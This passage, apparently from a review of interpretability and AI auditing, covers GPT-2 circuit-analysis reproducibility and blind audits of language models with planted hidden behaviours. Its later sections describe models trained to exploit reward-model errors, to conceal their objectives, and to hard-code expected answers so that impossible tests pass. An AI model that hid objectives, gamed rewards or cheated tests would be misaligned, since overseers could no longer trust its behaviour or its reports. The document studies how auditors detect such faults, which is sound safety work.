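4. Explain, again with evidence, how the parts combine into larger ones, until a single explanation runs from the inputs to the output.

A regression with 10,000 arbitrary features fails the fourth step, because saying "they all add up" is true but explains almost nothing. The model might still pass if the features fall into meaningful groups, such as blood tests and medicines.

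Merry and colleagues demonstrate the criterion on PREDICT, a formula for the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use the formula, which has 12 predictors and three interactions. Merry and colleagues explain each predictor, combine the predictors into four clinical groups, and then combine the groups into the final risk.

The published demonstration contains errors that a reader can find by checking its claims against its own numbers. It states that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios printed beneath (1.09 for women and 1.08 for men) mean an increase of 8–9%. It also states that diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70, but the printed coefficients give multipliers of about 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men at 40, and 1.3 and 1.2 at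 70.

Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand. The published version doesn't yet meet their criterion, which requires the explanation of every part to be valid, but the corrections are easy.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way. The audience decides what counts as understandable and as good evidence, so two auditors with different audiences could reach different verdicts. The criterion also does not measure whether an explanation is useful. Merry and colleagues expect writing and checking an explanation to require a lot of resources.

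They argue that densely connected neural networks usually fail because nothing in their structure marks out meaningful parts. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so an auditor has no obvious place to start. Even a network with 336 connections has about 10^101 possible subsets of connections to consider, but that number alone is weaker evidence, since a regression with 336 inputs has just as many subsets and its parts are obvious.

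Smart Check would probably pass because it has 15 curves and a simple rule for combining them. It would pass both before and after the city's correction, because the criterion tests whether people can explain the model, not whether it is right.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

Several studies support Rudin's view that readable models often lose little accuracy on tables of data. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) compared models that predict long-term unemployment in Switzerland, a task close to Amsterdam's, and found that EBMs did nearly as well as the best black boxes. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the neural network TabICL and 0.8439 for CatBoost, a leading method that combines decision trees. The EBM took a tenth of a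 second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Other evidence shows that readable models can be less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box ranked 91.7% of random pairs of cases correctly, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with post-hoc explanations can be a good combination.

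Black-box models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that train on many tables in advance and then take a new table as input. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of them, includes results for 98 classification data sets from the BeyondArena benchmark. On average, the error of the best method on each data set was 10% lower than that of the leading foundation model, 22% lower than that of LightGBM (a tuned combination of decision trees) and 31% lower than that of tuned linear models.

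Linear models are more rigid than EBMs, so the 31% probably overstates what a city would lose by choosing an EBM. But a finding that EBMs match tree-based methods no longer shows that they match the best available model. Any loss from using an EBM has to be measured for each task, which is a good argument for Rudin's weaker proposal. In Amsterdam, a more powerful model might only have reproduced the caseworkers' questionable labels more accurately.

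A large enough gain in performance could justify a black box. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five understandable measurements and detects 75% of cases, while the other uses hundreds and detects 85%. Rejecting the second model on principle could lead to avoidable deaths, unless that model also raises many more false alarms. But the article argues that such gaps often exist because developers have invested too little in the interpretable alternative.

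### Why images and language are different

Additive models work when each feature means roughly the same thing whatever the others are. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose performance when the outcome depends mostly on interactions among many features. Having four addresses on a welfare form means roughly the same thing whatever else is on the form, but a bright pixel in a chest X-ray could belong to a rib, a chest tube or the background, depending on thousands of other pixels. An image 224 pixels square has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a model with enough pair terms to recognise a lung would be far too large to read.

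Language has the same problem. The word "bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" but not in "nowhere near as bad as the critics said", and the meaning of a sentence can depend on a paragraph several pages earlier.

Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples. A person can then inspect the comparisons. But an ordinary neural network usually still computes the features used to measure similarity, so only the last stage is readable.

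Nobody has built even a partly readable model with abilities comparable to those of frontier language models. An auditor who wants to explain a frontier model has to look for understandable parts in a network that its developers did not design to be read.

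## Repeated circuit analyses of GPT-2

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out, often by looking for circuits. The language-model circuit they have studied most is in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In August 2026 Mahale published a test of whether analysts who chose different but defensible settings would reach the same conclusion about this model. Pairs of analyses disagreed 73% of the time.

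### The name-completion task

In the indirect object identification task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", because John is giving the drink. The task suits researchers because the rule is simple, only two names are plausible, and they can produce thousands of test sentences by putting new names into a few templates.

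GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive difference means the model gave "Mary", the correct name, the higher score.

### Activation patching

To find out which components produce the right name, researchers swap activations between two runs of the model. This is activation patching, and it takes four steps:

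1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the same structure but without the information needed for the answer, such as "Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones from the original sentence.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards "Mary".

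The score for component k is:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted sentence with k patched) − F(corrupted sentence)

F is the chosen measure, here the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Suppose F is 4 for the original sentence, 0 for the corrupted one, and 1 after patching one component. The component scores 1, so patching it restored a quarter of the original logit difference.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the run on the original sentence. Restoring activations tests whether a component is enough to bring back some of the behaviour, and corrupting them tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

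### From 32,491 connections to a circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and one block that processes the information at each word. An attention head has three inputs, and each input can receive information from every component in the earlier layers. If the incoming words and the final prediction also count as components, the model has 32,491 connections between components.

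A circuit is a small part of this network that can do the task almost alone. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, starts with all the connections and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from the corrupted sentence. If the model's predictions hardly change, ACDC removes that connection for good and moves on to the next. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the rule for removing connection e from the current circuit C:

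KL(p_full ‖ p_(C without e)) < τ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the full and reduced models give the next word identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The analyst chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Faster algorithms use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

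The analyst then tests the finished circuit by running the model on the original sentence, with corrupted signals on every connection outside the circuit. The circuit passes if the model still gives "Mary" the higher probability.

### How the test affects the fidelity score

Wang and colleagues found the best-known GPT-2 circuit for this task largely by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

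| Change to the test | Effect on the fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Corrupt individual connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from one corrupted sentence instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Corrupt every word position instead of only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

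A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so the two match poorly, although a reader might think the score is excellent.

The last change in the table affects only how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. The circuit's total is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. But its percentages on the two sentences are 50% and 150%, which average 100%. The second calculation gives the circuit a perfect score, though it matches the model on neither sentence. In the real data, Miller and colleagues similarly found that the circuit came close to the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few scores were tens of thousands of percent.

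Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each of which had tested circuits in a different way. Some of these differences mean that the studies were answering different questions. Replacing a component's activations with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it should be. An analyst who uses zeros therefore tends to find a larger circuit, because the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name is needed.

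Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny models compiled from a known program, so the true circuit was known. Three search algorithms appeared to miss part of it, but the answer key was based on replacing activations with zeros, while the algorithms replaced them with activations from other inputs. Once Miller and colleagues matched the key to the method and made all three algorithms test individual connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly. A circuit reported in an audit is therefore incomplete without the replacement method used to find it.

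### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues varied how a finished circuit is tested, while Mahale varied the search for the circuit and asked whether the changes would alter what an analyst told a regulator. The study covers seven choices an analyst must make, with every option taken from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 ways to analyse GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Mahale publicly registered the plan, with a timestamp, before running the main analysis.

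A program then turned each circuit into a structured statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. The statement covers features such as the circuit's size class and the band of layers it occupies. The program applies fixed rules, so the same circuit always produces the same statement and disagreements cannot come from wording.

Mahale measured agreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the share of all pairs of analyses that give different statements. The modal share is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. For example, if ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 of the 45 possible pairs agree and 31 disagree. The flip rate is then 31/45, or 0.69, and the modal share is 5/10, or 0.5.

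Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two analysts who each picked one of these 7,561 at random would have reported different statements 73.2% of the time (the flip rate). The most common statement came from 41.1% of these combinations (the modal share).

Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric, the measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, lowered the flip rate by 13.8 percentage points, to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other six analysis choices helped less. Mahale concludes that a regulator who standardised a single choice and declared the problem solved would be badly mistaken.

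### The effect of circuit size

Much of the disagreement was about the circuit's size. The analyses produced circuits of ten different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. Comparing only circuits of the same size cut the flip rate to about 27%, a larger drop than standardising any of the seven choices produced. The rate was still above the limit Mahale had set in advance. The last column gives the flip rate for random circuits.

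| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% flip rate is an average over all same-size pairs, and it makes the method look more stable than it is for most sizes. Every analysis that ended with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, probably because a circuit that large reaches nearly every layer. Without those two sizes, the flip rate is about 45%.

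The comparison with random circuits is more encouraging. Weighting the last column in the same way gives random circuits a flip rate of about 42%, so the real circuits were more stable overall. This advantage comes entirely from circuits of 200 connections or fewer. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits had lower flip rates, but this is only weak evidence against the real ones, because large random circuits are probably spread so evenly over the network that they all fit one description. The search algorithms seem to pick out something about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to describe it in the same way.

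### How far the result can be trusted

A script recomputes every headline figure in the study from the raw results, and readers can recalculate the same-size flip rate from the table.

The discarded analyses are a bigger concern. Mahale dropped 52.3% of the combinations under a rule fixed in advance, which left some metrics over-represented among the rest. One of the seven search objectives listed in the software's documentation did not run on this task. The flip rate might have been higher or lower if every combination had worked.

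Counting every combination equally may also exaggerate the disagreement between competent analysts. A third of the surviving analyses ended with circuits of only 10 connections. Accuracy across the ten circuit sizes ranged from 51% to 95%, where guessing between two names would give 50%. If the smallest circuits were near 51%, as seems likely, a careful analyst would have rejected them and tried other settings. These small circuits cannot account for all the disagreement, since the flip rate was still over 50% at 1,000 and 2,000 connections.

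Adding settings could lower the measured flip rate if most of them produced the most common statement. The rate is therefore not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the software lacked at least one defensible way of replacing activations.

The study's most important limit is that it covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, with 924 combinations and criteria for what would count as a failure to replicate. Mahale has also designed a second task, but neither experiment had been run when the study was written. Larger models have more layers and components for analysts to disagree about, but their circuits might also be more clearly separated, so it is hard to guess whether the flip rate would rise or fall.

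### A rule for filing circuit evidence

Mahale proposes a procedure for deciding whether a claim based on a circuit is stable enough to file with a regulator:

1. List the choices in the analysis and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. It must follow fixed rules and cannot be a language model.
3. Run the combinations and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
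4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance.
5. Report both numbers, how many analyses failed under each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of the same size.

A tolerance of 5% would require at least 95% of the analyses to produce the same claim. The GPT-2 result would pass only with a tolerance of about 59%, which no certification body is likely to accept.

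The rule has a practical advantage over the requirements in the AI Act, which contain no test of fidelity. The company has to show how much its conclusion depends on the settings it chose, so the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct.

A company could still game the rule by listing only options that agree, or by making a vague claim, such as "The circuit includes attention heads in several layers", that would hold under almost any settings. Similarly, in Mahale's data, the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections pass with a modal share of 100%, but random circuits of those sizes also all give a single statement. A regulator could address this by requiring the company to show that random circuits do not pass too, although agreement would still not prove the claim true.

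Computing time could be another obstacle. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for a project that extracted 75 main circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Thousands of repetitions on a frontier model would take much longer.

### Several correct circuits in one network

Two analysts can find different circuits without either being wrong. Suppose a network has two routes that carry the name "Mary" to the output, and either is enough on its own. An algorithm that tests the first route first will delete it, because removing it changes nothing, and then keep the second, which is now essential. An algorithm that starts with the second route will keep the first. Both circuits work perfectly, but they share no components, so their Jaccard overlap is zero.

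Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable an important attention head in a language model, other heads sometimes partly compensate.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to search completely, so the team could list every explanation that met the field's usual standards. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal behaviour. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. An auditor who finds one circuit that works therefore has little reason to assume it is the only one.

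### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits may describe the same computation. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, later sees the start of that sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. On each model, the researchers ran ACDC separately on common words, rare words and groups in between, three times for each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits in total.

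The circuits differed, and in the largest model only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same group of words. But a circuit from one run worked just as well on another run's data. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one group of words improved performance on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

The strongest evidence comes from swapping activations between groups. In the four larger models, the researchers took the activations from a sequence in one group, such as common words, and put them into a run on a sequence from another, such as rare words. The model then gave the first sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same group. The researchers also deliberately trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and they detected the difference with their method. Their failure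 to find a difference in the Pythia models is therefore evidence that there isn't one, at least for this task and at the level of whole components.

If the same were true of GPT-2, Mahale's analyses would describe one mechanism in different ways. That would still be a problem for a regulator reading the statements, but a less serious one. Mahale rejects this reading because the circuits hardly overlapped, with a median Jaccard overlap of 4%, and tended to get different sentences right.

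The low overlap is the weaker reason, because differences in circuit size probably explain part of it. If one circuit has 10 connections and another has 10,000, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

For the second reason, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

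Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of sentences. Circuits with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would have matched on about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is good evidence that the 7,561 analyses did not all find the same thing. It is weaker evidence about the circuits that work, because two circuits that are barely better than guessing will have unrelated errors whatever the full model does. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the more accurate circuits, which is harder to dismiss. But those circuits made few errors, and the corrupted signals outside the circuit might have made those errors random.

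The same calculation weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' supporting results. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Judging by the circuits' average accuracies, chance alone would produce roughly 79% to 92% agreement. Their conclusion therefore depends on the results from swapping activations and on how well circuits transferred between groups of words.

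The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and mostly used one algorithm with settings chosen once for each model, whereas Mahale kept the task the same and changed the analyst's settings. One algorithm may keep finding versions of the same mechanism while different algorithms and metrics lead to different ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based algorithm at the same circuit sizes, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports a more encouraging result about a different kind of stability. It followed circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters through training, and Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise its finding as a stable algorithm with changing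 components. That result is about whether the model's mechanism persists, and doesn't show whether another analyst's settings would reveal it.

### Keeping what most analyses find

*The Parliament in the Model* suggests running the search under many settings and keeping only the connections that appear in more than half of the results. This would remove many connections that a single run includes by chance. Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues give the idea some support. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of their five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

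A majority vote can fail for the network with two routes. If half the analyses keep the first route and half keep the second, neither has a majority, and the combined circuit has no route. Something similar happened when Bayat Makou and colleagues required a connection to appear in all five conditions. In the largest model, the remaining circuit kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. An auditor who combines circuits this way has to test the combined circuit again, and should report common alternatives as well as the connections that most analyses kept.

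### Two conflicting papers and a third

Researchers also disagree about what a network's parts do. A well-known case concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Given two reorderings of five objects, the network must predict the result of doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that such a network turns each permutation into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up but concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and uses these sets to narrow down the answer.

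In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both papers had missed. The matrices permute a small set of learned vectors, just as the permutations rearrange the objects. This structure explains the matrices in the first paper and helps explain the sets in the second.

Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test than most circuit studies. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A wrong explanation can lower the minimum the program proves, but can't raise it above the true accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum with less work than trying every input. Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 possible pairs to check. Using the new explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times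 faster than checking every pair. Using the two earlier explanations, it proved no useful minimum.

A second auditor can rerun such a proof and get the same answer without trusting the first auditor's judgment. But more than half of the networks did not reach the 95% guarantee, even though they are tiny and their task is exactly defined. Nobody can list all the sentences GPT-2 might receive or define the right continuation of each, so the method is far from working on language models.

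### Guidelines for auditing interpretability research

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for shared auditing guidelines. They say the two accounts can't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. That only partly explains the problem, since the second paper had recreated the first one's set-up. Wu and colleagues settled the dispute by finding a better explanation and testing it more strictly, and a checklist alone might not have led them to do either.

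Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They give the example of an online forum comment reporting that a researcher had retested the GPT-2 name-completion circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone deciding whether to rely on the circuit would want to know this but could easily miss it.

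They also set out ten steps for auditing an activation-patching study:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked into them.
4. Check that the corrupted prompts look natural and really do change the model's behaviour.
5. Check that the metric suits the hypothesis.
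6. Check that the patched components match the claim.
7. Measure performance on the original and corrupted prompts before patching.
8. Reproduce some of the results.
9. Repeat the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal claim, look for components that duplicate each other, and record the limits.

Their worked example is an invented study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study claims that certain components make the model answer "urgent". The auditors reproduce its results with new seeds and find nothing wrong until they check the metric, which is only the probability of "urgent". When they recalculate the results using the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components have no effect or a negative one.

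This can happen because the model also assigns probability to other words. Suppose patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and that of "non-urgent" from 25% to 40%. The component supports "urgent" by the first measure, but the model now favours "non-urgent" slightly more than before. The auditors reject the claim and ask for a new study. They would have missed the problem if they had stopped after reproducing the published results.

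The ten steps do not include repeating the method on a random network, a check that Lan and colleagues recommend elsewhere. This check should probably be compulsory, because descriptions of sparse autoencoder features could score about as well on random models as on trained ones.

The ninth step comes closest to Mahale's approach, but it does not specify how many alternatives to try or how much the conclusion may change. Two auditors could complete the step, both find that the claim holds under 60% of the settings, and still disagree about whether the study passed. Setting a minimum modal share before the audit would prevent that disagreement.

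## Auditors searching for planted behaviours in language models

Nobody knows the true circuit behind GPT-2's name completion, so analysts can agree about it and still be wrong. Researchers who audit larger language models can avoid this problem by planting a fault. One group secretly trains an unwanted behaviour into a model, and other people or AI systems try to find it. Researchers can then check the findings against the planted behaviour, a ground truth that the audits of credit models lacked.

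Researchers can test auditing methods on a model they have trained to behave in a particular way, such as recommending one brand of painkiller whenever a user mentions a headache. An auditor who reports exactly that is right, one who reports a general bias towards medicines is partly right, and one who reports nothing has missed it. The researchers can repeat the trial with other auditors and count how often each method works. They call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease.

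### Anthropic's blind auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a trial, which the AI company Anthropic ran with four teams of researchers. The planted fault involved a reward model, a network that imitates human judges by scoring a chatbot's responses during training. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They used specially written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

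The model also exploited errors that this second stage of training had left out. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the documents' claim that reward models favour them. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high reward-model scores. The researchers also trained it not to admit this objective.

The four teams did not know how Anthropic had trained the model. After an initial investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain what caused that behaviour and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

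The three teams with access to a sample of the training data all found the answer. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, did not. The decisive evidence was a very small set of training documents about reward-model errors. Once a team had found these, it could read the full list of errors or question the model about them.

Auditors also found clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of its answer, the rest sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's fault.

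### Sparse autoencoders and a simple search

The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Heap and colleagues tested on trained and random models. Anthropic used one because a single neuron rarely corresponds to one clear concept. If a neuron is active for both recipes and legal contracts, its activity alone does not show which the model is processing.

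A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a sum of learned patterns:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a pattern called a feature, fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examined which sparse autoencoder features became active. One of these features was most active on documents about reward-model errors, which seemed to reveal information that the model had learned but did not disclose. Anthropic then found the documents equally well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. The team's success is therefore weak evidence that an auditor needs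 a sparse autoencoder.

A harder test was more favourable to feature analysis. When the model added chocolate to an omelette, a semantic search using the recipe found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. The researchers turned those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This result supports an explanation that a list of active features would only suggest.

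### AI agents as repeatable auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools and work through a task in steps) can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick to their early hypotheses, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

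If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten will succeed about 75% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise which of the ten reports is right. The 13% and 42% may also be too high for other models, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents.

### AuditBench's 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

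The researchers planted each behaviour by training half of the models on conversations that demonstrated it and half on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each investigation had four steps:

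1. The agent received the ability to converse with the model and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, one extra tool.
2. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. It named ten behaviours that the model might be hiding.
4. Another language model, which had the right answer, judged whether any of the ten matched it.

With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the full experiment comprised 11,648 investigations. This table gives some of the average success rates.

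| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
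| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues a text outside any conversation. For the three best tools, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the results.

User sampling with varied prompts worked especially well on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. These models tended to write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could compare the feedback those users received with the feedback given to others. On the models with weaker concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for the document-trained model and 14 of 16 for the conversation-trained one. An agent that could only converse with the models rarely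 found it, and none of the white-box tools helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they do not use the model's activations. But an outside auditor may not be able to use them through an ordinary chat service, which controls the format of the conversation. So an auditor who is granted "black-box access" by a company should ask what kinds of input it allows.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs with document-trained models and, by implication, in only about 31% of runs with conversation-trained ones. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

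The success rates rest on a lenient criterion, since the agent could make nine wrong predictions and still succeed. Every model contained a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not test whether an auditor can recognise a model without one. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor finds 58% of the faults and never raises a false alarm. The auditor would catch 29 faulty models and pass the other 71, but 21 of those (30%) would be faulty.

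### What the white-box tools added

AuditBench tested four kinds of white-box tool:

- **Sparse autoencoders** listed the features that were most active on 50 standard prompts.
- The **logit lens** applied the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer, to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there.
- **Steering vectors** changed the activations while the model wrote. To steer towards honesty, the researchers subtracted the activations for a deceptive response from those for an honest one, then added a multiple of the difference at every position.
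- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words.

White-box tools helped most clearly with a document-trained model that had the weaker concealment and criticised AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the black-box tools with varied prompts succeeded in 15, so the auditor did not need white-box access to find this behaviour.

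Even with the same useful tool, model and written instructions, two auditors could easily disagree. The 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder form 120 pairs, and in 64 of them (53%) one run found the behaviour and the other did not.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across all the document-trained models with weaker concealment, but left it at about 34% on the corresponding conversation-trained models. With stronger concealment, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse than agents that could only converse with the model. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

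Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, because the steered models' outputs often included false admissions of faults, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with conversation alone, and 88% against 0% for activation oracles on the regulation model. They later found a data error that had taught many of the models with stronger concealment to write the user's replies as well as their own. They retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. Prompting with varied inputs remained the best approach. The regulation model did not have the error, so the change from 0 to 1 success in 16 was probably ordinary variation between runs.

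### Useful evidence that agents missed

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each tool's output contained evidence of it. Some tools did well in this test but did not help agents find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason was that agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also wrote poor prompts for prefilling, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

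Some tools distracted agents from better methods. With conversation alone, agents found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's summaries they found it in only 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. The summaries did help agents identify models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64.

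Agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. If the judge in a test of an explanation tool already knows the right answer, the test will therefore overestimate how much the tool helps a real auditor.

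*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri agents different background material, such as sample transcripts from a related test, and found that this could also change their results. A second auditor would need the same material to repeat the audit.

### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors use model diffing to look for changes between two versions of a model. It is useful when a company has fine-tuned an existing model, meaning trained it further, and the auditor also has the original.

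*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies this to AuditBench. It subtracts the original weights from the new ones and splits each table of differences, ΔW, into simple patterns in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

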